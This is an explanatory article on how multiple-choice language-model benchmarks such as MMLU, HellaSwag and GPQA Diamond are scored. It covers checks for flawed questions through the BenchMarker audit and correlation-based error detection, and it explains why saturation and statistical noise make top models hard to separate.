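# Benchmark saturation and evaluation cost in multiple-choice testing of language models, and why checking individual questions does not solve them

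## How a multiple-choice benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to language models (text-producing programs such as GPT, Claude and Gemini) to compare them. In a multiple-choice benchmark, each task is a question with a short list of possible answers, and the score is the share of questions that a model gets right. The format is popular because a computer can mark the answers and other researchers can repeat the test on the same questions.

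A multiple-choice benchmark can fail in several ways. Some of its questions may be flawed, for example because the answer key is wrong. The best models may all score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation. A full run can also cost more than the people who need the result can afford. These problems arise at different stages between the individual question and the final percentage.

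### Items, keys and distractors

An item is one benchmark question and its answer options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) divides an item into a stem, which is the text of the question, and a set of choices. The choices include one best answer and several distractors, which are options meant to be wrong. The key is the option that the benchmark marks as correct.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running evaluations, includes an example from a set of grade-school science questions. The stem is a question about which material makes up most of Earth's core, and the options are A basalt, B iron, C magma and D quartz. The key is B. A marking program compares the model's answer only with the key, so if someone had entered C as the key by mistake, a model that answered "iron" would lose the mark.

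### The benchmarks that recur

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes how students collected its 15,908 four-option questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for medical licensing exams. The test set had 14,079 of these questions, and the version that Gu and colleagues run has 14,042.

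Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-Pro*, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions. They removed the MMLU questions that at least five of eight small models answered correctly, added college-level science problems, and used GPT-4-Turbo to raise the number of options from four to ten. Human experts then deleted distractors that were also correct, which left 83% of the questions with ten options and an average of 9.47 options per question.

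HellaSwag tests common sense. Each item has the opening of a video caption or how-to article and four possible endings. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used the real ending as the correct answer, generated wrong endings with a language model, and kept those that a second model misclassified as real but people recognized as wrong. The full set has about 70,000 items, but evaluators commonly use only the 10,042 in the validation set.

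GPQA has 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 hard ones. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a question qualified for Diamond only if two independent experts answered it correctly and most non-experts, who could search the web, got it wrong.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of the same name, with 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Of these questions, 24% are multiple-choice with five or more options, and the rest ask for a short exact answer. The organisers sent a question to human reviewers only if leading models had failed at it.

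### Reading and marking an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Hendrycks and colleagues took the model's answers directly from these probabilities, without having it write anything. They showed the model a question with its lettered options, ended the prompt with "Answer:", and counted whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D had the highest probability as its answer.

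An evaluator can also leave out the letters. In the cloze format, the model receives only the stem, and the evaluator computes the probability of each option's text as a continuation. Long options are at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. Suppose one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.2 each and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.3 each. The short option has the higher total probability, 0.04 against 0.008, although the long one is more probable per token. Evaluators therefore often divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens or characters. This correction doesn't help with an option like "none of the above", which makes sense only next to the others.

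The choice between the two formats can change a score by more than 20 percentage points. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models both ways. Average accuracy on MMLU was 63.6% with letters and 40.1% in the cloze format, while on HellaSwag it was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% in the cloze format. Their explanation is that many MMLU questions require comparing the options, whereas a HellaSwag item is a text to continue, which is what language models are trained to do. Adding up to ten solved examples to the prompt narrowed the gap but often did not close it.

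Recent models usually write out their reasoning before answering, so a program has to find the answer in the text. For MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues search for the words "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, then try a second pattern, and if that also fails, pick an option at random. Other test programs prescribe a format, such as the word "ANSWER" and a letter in Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of the UK government's evaluation library. The version of GPQA Diamond in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) shuffles the options and accepts only an exact match with the correct letter. For Humanity's Last Exam, where most answers are free text, Phan and colleagues use another language model, o3-mini, as a judge that can accept a fraction in place of the equivalent decimal.

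The rule used to extract answers can change which model scores highest. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied five extraction rules to the MMLU answers of five reasoning models. Under a strict rule, the smallest of three Qwen3 models, with 8 billion parameters, scored higher than the versions with 14 and 32 billion. A more tolerant version of the same rule put the 14-billion model first. When the researchers instead gave each model its own reasoning and had it state the answer again, the largest model led with 87.1%, five points above its best result under any of the five rules. These are small open models from 2025, and the problem is less severe where models keep to the requested format. In *ABCD* (2026), a study of biases in multiple-choice testing, the program extracted about 98% of most models' answers on MMLU-Pro, but only 70–80% for two DeepSeek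 models.

Evaluators also need a rule for answers that remain unreadable, and their rules differ. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026), a ten-option test, counts them as wrong. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which covers early-grade literacy, sends them to a judge model and excludes any the judge cannot resolve. Suppose a model gives 80 correct, 15 wrong and 5 unreadable answers to 100 ten-option questions. Its score is 80% if unreadable answers count as wrong, 84.2% (80 out of 95) if the evaluator drops them, and 80.5% on average if the scoring program picks an option at random for each. The choice of rule made little difference in Bayram's five complete runs, because at most 23 of 12,000 answers per model were unreadable.

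### Accuracy and the guessing score

Each answer scores 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the mean of these scores, so easy and hard questions count equally. A model that answers 320 of 400 questions correctly has an accuracy of 80%.

A random guess among k options is right with probability 1/k. The guessing score is therefore 25% on MMLU, HellaSwag and GPQA Diamond, which have four options per question. On MMLU-Pro it is about 11% rather than 10%, because some questions have fewer than ten options. On Humanity's Last Exam it is at most 4.8%, because only 24% of the questions offer options, and at most a fifth of guesses on those are right.

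A simple correction takes guessing out of the score. Suppose a model can answer a share c of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected accuracy a is then c + (1 − c)/k, and solving for c gives

c = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

With four options, the adjustment turns an accuracy of 80% into 73.3% and an accuracy of 25% into zero. It assumes blind guessing, which is crude because a model that cannot find the answer may still rule out two of the distractors. Bayram offers the adjusted figure only as a reference value, but it helps to interpret one of his results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 93.7% on 981 questions with five options and 83.1% on the same questions after he added five more options to each. The adjusted scores are 92.1% and 81.2%, a gap of 10.9 points compared with 10.6 for the raw scores. If the model had known as many answers with ten options as with five, the lower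 odds of a lucky guess would have reduced its raw score by less than one point. On most of the questions it got right with five options but wrong with ten, the model chose an added option, and some of those options may also be correct.

A model can also score below the guessing score. Phan and colleagues sent a multiple-choice question to review only if leading models did worse on it, on average, than random guessing. Questions that pass such a filter tend to have wrong options that those models often choose.

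### The standard error of a score

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its authors could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. A mark that equals 1 with probability s and otherwise 0 has a variance of s(1 − s). The mean of n independent marks has a variance n times smaller, and the square root of that is the standard error:

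SE = √( s(1 − s) / n ).

For an accuracy of 80% on 400 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 76% to 84%. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, halving it requires four times as many questions.

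In December 2025 Inspect Evals reported 65.2% for GPT-5.1 on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 3.4 points, and 92.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Both standard errors match the formula, and the second is smaller because s(1 − s) shrinks as the score s approaches 100%.

| Benchmark | Questions in a full run | Options per question | Guessing score | Standard error at 80% accuracy |
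|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 4 | 25% | 0.3 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | up to 10 | about 11% | 0.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 4 | 25% | 0.4 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4 | 25% | 2.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 5 or more, on 24% of questions | under 5% | 0.8 points |

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests break this assumption when they ask many questions about one passage, since a model that misreads the passage may get all of those questions wrong. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the true standard error was three times what the simple formula gives.

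A benchmark score varies partly because the model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt, and partly because of which questions were chosen. Repeated attempts reduce only the first kind of variation. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds. A wrong answer key or a poor rule for extracting answers also causes errors, and these do not average out when the same fault affects many questions.

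### Select, score, aggregate

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, describe any evaluation as three steps. The evaluator selects questions from the benchmark, scores the model's answer to each, and aggregates the results into one number. For a model m and a benchmark Q:

result = AGGREGATE of SCORE(m, q) over all q in SELECT(Q).

Ordinary accuracy is the special case in which the evaluator uses every question, scores each answer 0 or 1, and takes the mean. Each step can be done differently. Gu and colleagues run a random 1,000 of HellaSwag's 10,042 questions, which raises the standard error at 80% accuracy from 0.4 to 1.3 points. They accept the larger error because differences in prompt wording usually change scores by more. The letter and cloze formats are two ways to score an answer. Hofmann and colleagues replace the mean with an estimate of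 the model's ability that accounts for the difficulty of each question.

Whether an item is sound depends on its own stem, options and key. A fault in any of these affects the scoring step, where the program compares an answer with the key. Balepur and colleagues built their tool to check for faults within questions and explicitly left saturation to future work.

Whether a benchmark can tell models apart depends on both its questions and the models being tested, and evaluators judge this by comparing the models' total scores. In the first MMLU results, the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, all about as good as guessing, while the largest scored 43.9%. The test clearly separated the largest model from the others but gave almost no information about how the other three ranked. Saturation is the corresponding problem at the top of the scale, where models' scores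 are too close together to rank them reliably.

The cost of an evaluation depends on how many questions the evaluator selects and how much text the model produces for each. Bayram put the cost of running GPT-6 Astra once through 6,200 five-option questions with low reasoning effort at $7.16. A single test like this is cheap, but developers also test a model repeatedly while training it. Hofmann and colleagues needed more than 13 million marked answers to track the performance of six models on six benchmarks during training.

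## What checks on individual questions look for and find

Evaluators can look for flawed questions by examining the text of each one or by studying how a large number of models answered it. Balepur and colleagues built BenchMarker to examine the text. It uses language models as judges to look for copies of a question on the web, options that give away the answer, and poor writing. Researchers at Stanford University developed a statistical method that looks only at which models got each question right.

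### Copies on the web

If a question and its answer are on a public web page, a model may have seen both during training and may reproduce the memorized answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination. Developers rarely disclose their training data in full, so BenchMarker searches the web instead. It sends the question stem and the correct answer to Google, and GPT-5 checks whether any of the resulting pages contains the question word for word or nearly so. A page that only states the relevant fact does not count.

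Finding a question online shows that models could have been trained on it, but not that any of them were. Moore and Diana (2026) make the same distinction in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, a review of automated question checking.

### Options without the question

Some questions have options that give the answer away. The usual test is to show a model only the options, without the question, and see how often it still picks the correct answer. Balepur and colleagues argue that this test exaggerates the problem, because a model can also succeed by inferring the question from the options and answering it. In their example, the options include styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink in the list, or because it worked out that the question is probably about recycling.

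BenchMarker therefore also tests whether models can infer the question. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each receive only the options, choose an answer and guess the question. A judge model compares each guess with the real question. The tool reports a shortcut only if a majority of the three models choose the correct answer without inferring the question.

This rule also counts lucky guesses as shortcuts. If three models guessed blindly and independently among four options, at least two would match the answer key on 16% of questions. Real models do not guess independently, so this is only a rough estimate, but it is a reason to treat shortcut rates of 5% or 10% as weak evidence of shortcuts.

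### Nineteen rules for writing a question

The third check is based on a list of writing flaws in nursing exams that Marie Tarrant and colleagues published in 2006. Teachers in many subjects have used the list since. BenchMarker's version has 19 rules.

| Aim | Rules |
|---|---|
| Clear wording | Clear language; one focused question; the whole problem stated in the stem; no unnecessary information; no vague terms such as "often"; no negative stems such as "which is NOT"; no blanks or unfinished sentences |
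| One answer and real alternatives | Exactly one best answer; plausible distractors; no combinations such as "A and B only"; no "all of the above"; no "none of the above"; numbers in ascending order |
| No giveaways | Options of similar length; options that fit the stem grammatically; no words from the stem repeated in the correct answer; no logical cues; no convergence cues; no unjustified absolute terms |

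Some violations make a question unanswerable. One benchmark question asks where to get something woollen that nobody can wear, and its options include both a fabric store and a clothing factory. Other violations help a test-taker who knows nothing about the subject guess the answer. In a convergence cue, for example, the correct answer combines pieces of the distractors. One item's options are an abundance of fire, no snow at all, a plethora of snow, and frogs falling from the sky. The correct answer, a plethora of snow, is the only option that mentions both snow and a large amount of something.

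Many rule violations are harmless. One item lists lengths of 18, 22, 20, 30 and 28 centimetres, which breaks the rule on ascending order but is unlikely to confuse a language model. Moore and Diana note that an absolute term can be right in a mathematical statement, and some researchers add "none of the above" on purpose to see whether a model will reject every other option. BenchMarker still applies all 19 rules, to provide one standard for general benchmarks.

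A judge model checks each rule separately, and these checks account for most of the cost of running the tool. The prompt for each check contains the rule, a definition, six example questions, three of them flawed, and an instruction to pass a question when in doubt. Educators who use the rubric consider a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules, and Balepur and colleagues use the same threshold.

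*An Automatic Question Usability Evaluation Toolkit* (Moore, Costello and colleagues, 2024) describes SAQUET, a predecessor of BenchMarker designed for teachers. SAQUET relies mostly on text matching and older language-processing tools, and uses GPT-4 for only six of its 19 rules. BenchMarker also has 19 rules, but they differ slightly from SAQUET's, so flaw counts from the two tools are not comparable. For example, only SAQUET has a rule against options that are all true-or-false statements. SAQUET also flags a question when the correct option is the longest, whereas BenchMarker requires all options to have similar length.

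### How well the judges agree with people

Balepur and colleagues assembled 8,042 human judgments to test their judges. Of these, 4,123 were existing expert labels on student exam questions. The team produced the rest by labelling 229 questions for copies, 271 for shortcuts, and 3,419 pairs of a benchmark question and a writing rule. A second researcher repeated part of each task and agreed with the first at least 84% of the time.

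When flaws are rare, a judge can agree with people on most decisions without finding any flaws. Moore and colleagues used SAQUET to check 271 questions against 19 rules each, and it matched the human labels on 94.13% of the 5,149 decisions. But people had marked only 356 flaws, and Moore and Diana calculated that a program that never reported a flaw would have scored 93.09%. SAQUET matched the human labels on all 19 rules for only 38% of the questions.

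Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each side reports a flaw, then

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the check for copies, GPT-5 matched the human labels on 71.2% of questions. Chance agreement is 48.9%, so kappa is (0.712 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) = 0.44. The best judge's kappa was 0.61 for shortcuts and 0.53 for writing errors. The shortcut figure covers only the comparison between the guessed question and the real one, because the annotators checked only that step.

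The search for copies errs mainly by missing them, so it probably reports too few. Of the questions that GPT-5 reported as online, 86% were, but it found only about 56% of the copies that people found with four search engines. Google's programming interface returns fewer results than its public site. A cruder rule, which assumes a copy whenever the interface returns any page at all, did slightly better than GPT-5, with a kappa of 0.47. The researchers kept GPT-5 because it explains its decisions.

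Agreement on writing errors depends heavily on the rule being checked. The best open-weight judge, Cohere's Command R, reached a kappa of 0.94 at spotting "none of the above", but only 0.26 at deciding whether a question has a single best answer and 0.09 at spotting convergence cues. Agreement also depends on the kind of question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa was 0.53 on benchmark questions but only 0.33 on student exams.

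Small error rates add up over 19 rules. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 5% of the cases where a question obeys the rule, and these mistakes were independent, a quarter of faultless questions would be reported for two or more violations and fail the educators' threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on student exams imply a false-alarm rate of about 12%. BenchMarker should do better because it uses whichever model agreed best with people on each rule, but the share of questions with "two or more errors" is still sensitive to false alarms.

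This level of agreement is good enough for comparing two benchmarks, as long as the judges err about equally on both, and for giving a human reviewer a list of questions to look at first. It does not justify deleting a question automatically. Balepur and colleagues advise against relying on the tool alone, especially without human review.

### An audit of twelve benchmarks

The researchers ran BenchMarker on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks.

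| Benchmark | Subject and origin | Found online | Solved from options alone | Shortcut | Two or more writing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 subjects, student exams | 45% | 49% | 9% | 64% |
| ARC | School science, student exams | 38% | 55% | 6% | 43% |
| AQuA | Algebra, student exams | 17% | 22% | 20% | 44% |
| SAT | School mathematics, student exams | 24% | 38% | 21% | 25% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate subjects, experts with a model | 6% | 27% | 10% | 77% |
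| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions, researchers | 47% | 83% | 6% | 97% |
| HellaSwag | Common sense, model-generated | 0% | 84% | 14% | 100% |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense, crowd workers | 6% | 14% | 4% | 96% |
| Social IQa | Social situations, crowd workers | 0% | 52% | 23% | 95% |
| PIQA | Everyday physics, crowd workers | 5% | 88% | 20% | 92% |
| OpenBookQA | School science, crowd workers | 4% | 51% | 21% | 90% |
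| QASC | School science, crowd workers | 6% | 13% | 4% | 97% |

Questions from student exams turn up online more often than most others, largely because tutoring sites and flashcard collections reproduce them. TruthfulQA has the highest rate, with 47% of its questions found online, although they were written specially for it. Older benchmarks do not always have high rates. The search found essentially none of HellaSwag's questions, even though it dates from 2019.

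The shortcut rate in options-only tests depends heavily on how a shortcut is defined. On TruthfulQA, models shown only the answer options picked the correct one 83% of the time. In nearly all of those cases, they had also worked out roughly what the question was. BenchMarker does not count these cases as shortcuts, which lowers the rate to 6%. Averaged over the 12 benchmarks, the rate falls from 48% to 13%.

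Writing errors are far more common, and student exams have the fewest. The judges found two or more in 25% to 64% of exam questions, and in at least 77% of questions in every other benchmark. HellaSwag has the most, with at least two in every question and about eight in the average one. Some of these violations come from its format. It gives the model a text to continue, which almost always breaks the rules against unfinished sentences and against leaving the problem to the options. Other violations are harder to excuse, such as the grammatical mismatches that the judges found in 68% of HellaSwag questions and the multiple correct answers they found in 18%. They also reported more than one correct answer in 10% of MMLU questions.

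### Effects on scores and rankings

Ten models then answered the audited questions: three versions each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, two of Claude 4.5 and two of Command R. Their average accuracy, weighting each benchmark equally, was 0.75 on questions with two or more writing errors and 0.84 on the others. Accuracy was 0.78 on questions found online and 0.76 on the rest, although the gap on MMLU was ten percentage points. Models scored slightly lower on questions with shortcuts than on those without, at 0.73 against 0.77, which is the opposite of what would be expected if the shortcuts helped.

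The gap for writing errors is based partly on very small groups. Only about a dozen TruthfulQA questions had fewer than two errors, and no HellaSwag questions did. It is also unclear how much of the gap the errors cause. Bad wording can mislead a model, but judges may also be more likely to mark questions on hard subjects as flawed. Moore and Diana describe a study of 7,126 science and mathematics questions for students, in which automatically reported writing flaws explained 22% of the variation in difficulty overall but only 3% in mathematics.

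A benchmark's ability to separate models depends more on its questions' discrimination than on their difficulty. Discrimination is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with a model's ability. Balepur and colleagues estimated an average discrimination of 1.28 for questions with two or more writing errors and 1.33 for the others, though their text describes the difference the other way round. The gap is small, and ten models are few for such an estimate, but the result gives little reason to expect that badly written questions are mainly to blame when a benchmark stops telling models apart.

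The researchers also removed the flawed questions and ranked the ten models again. They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the number of places a model moves and n is the number of models. A value of 1 means that the order stays the same. Removing the questions found online left the order unchanged (ρ = 1.000), and so did removing the questions with shortcuts.

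Removing questions with two or more writing errors did change the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first, Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth, and four other models moved by one place. The new top three scored within a point of each other. The squared moves add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/990 = 0.927. Some movement is inevitable when a test gets much shorter, so the researchers also drew 100 random sets with the same number of questions. The average ρ for these sets was 0.986, and a significance test found that the drop to 0.927 was larger than chance would explain.

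The comparison shows that the choice of questions affected the ranking. As Moore and Diana point out, it does not show that fixing the errors would have had the same effect, because the remaining questions may differ from the removed ones in subject and difficulty. For example, the cleaned set contains no HellaSwag questions. A better experiment would repair the flawed questions and test every model on both versions.

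### Finding flawed questions from the answers

BenchMarker can miss a wrong answer key because none of its 19 rules covers whether the key is correct. For example, one MMLU econometrics question asks what a parsimonious model is, and the answer marked correct is that it includes too many variables, which is the opposite of the truth. The question is otherwise short, clear and grammatical.

Such a question leaves a trace in the results, because strong models tend to get it "wrong" while some weak ones get it "right". Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use this pattern to decide which questions experts should review. They start from the common practice of summing up a model by its total score, and assume that the total contains everything the answers can reveal about the model's ability. They also assume that, for a model of a given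 ability, success on one question does not affect success on another. Together these assumptions lead to the Rasch model, in which the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ)),

where θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. On every question, a more able model has a better chance. It follows that success on any two questions can't be negatively correlated across models, and that success on each question must correlate positively with the total score. A question that breaks this pattern contradicts the assumptions and deserves a closer look.

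For example, four models might have total scores of 90%, 80%, 60% and 50%. If the two best models answer a sound question correctly and the other two don't, the correlation between success on that question and total score is 0.95. If a question has a wrong answer key and only the model that scored 60% happens to pick the keyed option, the correlation is −0.37.

Truong and colleagues tried three measures of this kind: a question's correlation with the total score, its average correlation with all the other questions (using the tetrachoric correlation, which is designed for right-or-wrong data), and a coefficient that compares its links to the other questions with what chance would produce. They first tested the measures on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. All three found invalid questions faster than simpler methods,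 such as looking for questions on which the models' answers vary most. Each measure also missed some invalid questions that another found.

The main study ranked the questions in each of nine benchmarks by tetrachoric correlation, and experts examined the 50 most suspicious in each. Seven of the nine benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, including four selections from MMLU, the medical exam set MedQA and a collection of Thai exams. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals and a native speaker of Thai. The highest share of flawed questions they confirmed for any benchmark was 84%, or 42 of 50. Because those 50 were chosen as the most suspicious, this figure does not estimate the share of flawed questions in a whole benchmark.

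Many of the confirmed flaws would be hard to find with a list of writing rules. One question refers to "question 21", which the benchmark does not include. In a chemistry question, a formula from the stem was listed as the first option, which moved the correct answer out of the position given in the answer key. Text-recognition software misread a Thai seven as a three, which removed the correct answer from another question. Other faults were in the marking. On GSM8K, the marking program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", and marking problems like this made up 93% of the roughly 30 invalid cases found among the first 100 questions.

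### Why the statistical method needs models that disagree

If all four models in the example had failed the question, or all had passed it, no correlation could be calculated because their results would not vary. Similarly, ten versions of one system that share the same misconceptions provide little more information than one version. Human exams have thousands of varied test-takers, whereas Truong and colleagues had between 40 and 91 models per benchmark, many of them trained on similar data.

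They measured the effect on GSM8K by repeating the analysis with fewer models. The share of the top 50 questions that were actually invalid rose as they added models, and as they included more organisations, larger models and later release dates. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. The method also becomes harder to use as a benchmark gets easier, because a question that nearly every model answers correctly can correlate only weakly with the total score, even if nothing is wrong with it.

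The assumption that a benchmark measures a single ability can also fail. If most of its questions test factual recall and a few test arithmetic, a good arithmetic question may correlate negatively with the rest, because the models that calculate well may not be the ones that remember the most facts. A suspicious correlation is therefore a reason for an expert to read the question and decide whether it is flawed.

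*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) uses a more flexible relative of the Rasch model to test whether stronger models are more or less likely to agree with the answer key. The analysis used answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong label. Checks that rely on only a few models are much weaker. Moore and Diana report a test on clinical pharmacology questions that flagged a question whenever two language models agreed on an answer other than the key. It caught 35% of the faulty questions, and almost half of the questions it flagged were not faulty.

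Balepur and colleagues leave saturation, efficiency and diversity (the range of what a benchmark covers) to separate research. BenchMarker does not use the scores of the models being compared, so its results would be the same whether those models were 30 points apart or tied.

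## How a benchmark loses the power to separate strong models

A benchmark is useful for comparing models only if better models get clearly better scores. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models of the time. Their definition requires the top scores to be so close that chance could explain the differences, and to be near the ceiling, the highest score a model could get in practice. The ceiling can be below 100%, for example because even a perfect model would lose marks on questions with wrong answer keys.

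### Stagnation and human level

Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when the top scores are too close to rank but well below the ceiling. Suppose the five best models all score about 40% on a test of 500 questions. The test cannot rank them, but unlike a saturated test, it leaves plenty of room for higher scores. If a developer then finds a better training method and the next model scores 60%, the test is useful again because it separates the new model from the other five.

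The two are hard to tell apart in practice because nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, which is calculated from the top five scores, uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so it can be high in either case.

Their definition leaves out human performance. Reliable human scores are often missing, and models can still differ from each other after they have overtaken people. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, is an example of both. Specialists scored 81.3% on it, according to the benchmark directory LabIndex, but their answers also helped decide which questions went into the set, so the figure does not show how they would do on fresh questions. Models passed that score long ago, and the test could still separate them. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), GPT-5 has 85.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has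 95.5%, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

A good benchmark can saturate. If its questions measure what they are meant to measure, scores near the ceiling mean that the best models have mastered the task.

### GPQA Diamond near the ceiling

As of 1 September 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's list were Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (95.45%), GPT-5.6 Sol (95.20%) and Grok 4.6 (94.70%). The company no longer runs the test on new models because it considers the test saturated.

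Each of the 198 questions is worth about 0.5 points. Vals AI asks each question twice, once with instructions only and once with five solved examples, and the top scores match an average over the resulting 396 answers. If the scores are such averages, the first model got 378 answers right, the second 377 and the third 375.

The standard error of a score near 95% is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 198), or about 1.5 points. When two scores are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 2.2 points. To pass a 95% significance test, the difference must be at least 1.96 times that, or 4.3 points. The top three scores are within 0.75 points of each other, too close for this test to separate them.

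The same test, applied to the exact scores, cannot distinguish the top model from any of the next 23. The highest-ranked model that is clearly worse is Qwen 3.7 Max, in 25th place with 90.15%. The calculation treats the two answers to each question as one, which overstates the noise only slightly, because a second answer to the same question adds much less information than a new question would.

Results from the research group Epoch AI show that repeating a test reduces its error only slightly. The group runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-5, it reports a score of 84.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 2.6 under the formula for a single run. Most of the remaining error comes from having only 198 questions. Epoch AI also compared its scores for eight models with figures their developers had published or endorsed. It found no significant differences, even though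 some gaps were as large as 2.8 points. With this much error, the comparison could detect only large exaggerations.

Newer scores are slightly higher. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another public leaderboard, listed GPT-6 Astra with 96.3% and 96.1% at two settings, and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 95.3%. Differences between evaluators are now as large as differences between top models. Vals AI puts Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview one point ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, while Artificial Analysis' scores put it about one point behind, based on the 94.1% it received in June, according to LabIndex. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy evaluation, and none of the nine tests in the company's current overall index is multiple-choice.

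### How many questions a small gap requires

The same formula, turned around, gives the number of questions needed for a gap δ between two models with scores near s to reach the threshold:

n = 2 × 1.96² × s(1 − s) / δ².

For a gap of 0.5 points near 95%, this is 2 × 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.005², or about 14,600 questions. That is 74 times the size of GPQA Diamond and slightly more than the whole MMLU test.

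Even with 14,600 questions, an evaluator would miss a true gap of 0.5 points about half the time, because a gap of that size lies exactly at the threshold and chance can push the observed gap to either side. To detect it in four out of five attempts, the evaluator has to replace 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84 in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of questions to 29,800.

These figures assume that the two scores are independent, as if each model had taken a different test. Usually both models answer the same questions, and an evaluator can use that to reduce the noise.

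### Comparing models question by question

If model A and model B are given different questions, A may score higher only because its questions happened to be easier. If both answer the same questions, an easy set raises both scores, so much of the luck cancels out when the scores are compared.

To make a paired comparison, the evaluator sets aside every question that both models got right or both got wrong. What remains is u questions that only A got right and v questions that only B got right. The difference between the scores is (u − v)/n. If the models were equally good, each of the remaining questions would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures how far the split departs from this:

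z = (u − v) / √(u + v).

A z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 95% level. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing AI programming systems, recommends the z-test for pass-or-fail results.

The benefit of pairing depends on how many mistakes the models share. Suppose two models each miss 10 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share about half a missed question on average, and about 19 questions would separate them. The standard error of the difference would be √19/198, or 2.2 points, the same as without pairing. If the models miss eight of the same questions, only four separate them, and the standard error falls to √4/198, or 1.0 points.

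Miller expresses the gain through ρ, the correlation between the two models' marks across questions. For two models with the same standard error SE, it comes to

SE of the difference = SE × √(2(1 − ρ)).

With no correlation, this is the ordinary formula. At a correlation of 0.5, the difference between two scores is as noisy as a single score.

Real models are usually close to that second case. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is typically about equal to the variance of a single model's score. Pairing therefore reduces the standard error to about 70% of its unpaired value and halves the number of questions needed. Wang suggests that this pattern is so regular because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods.

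| Gap between two models near 95% | Unpaired: gap at the threshold | Unpaired: detected 4 times in 5 | Paired: gap at the threshold | Paired: detected 4 times in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 14,600 | 29,800 | 7,300 | 14,900 |
| 1 point | 3,650 | 7,460 | 1,820 | 3,730 |
| 2 points | 910 | 1,860 | 460 | 930 |
| 4 points | 230 | 470 | 110 | 230 |

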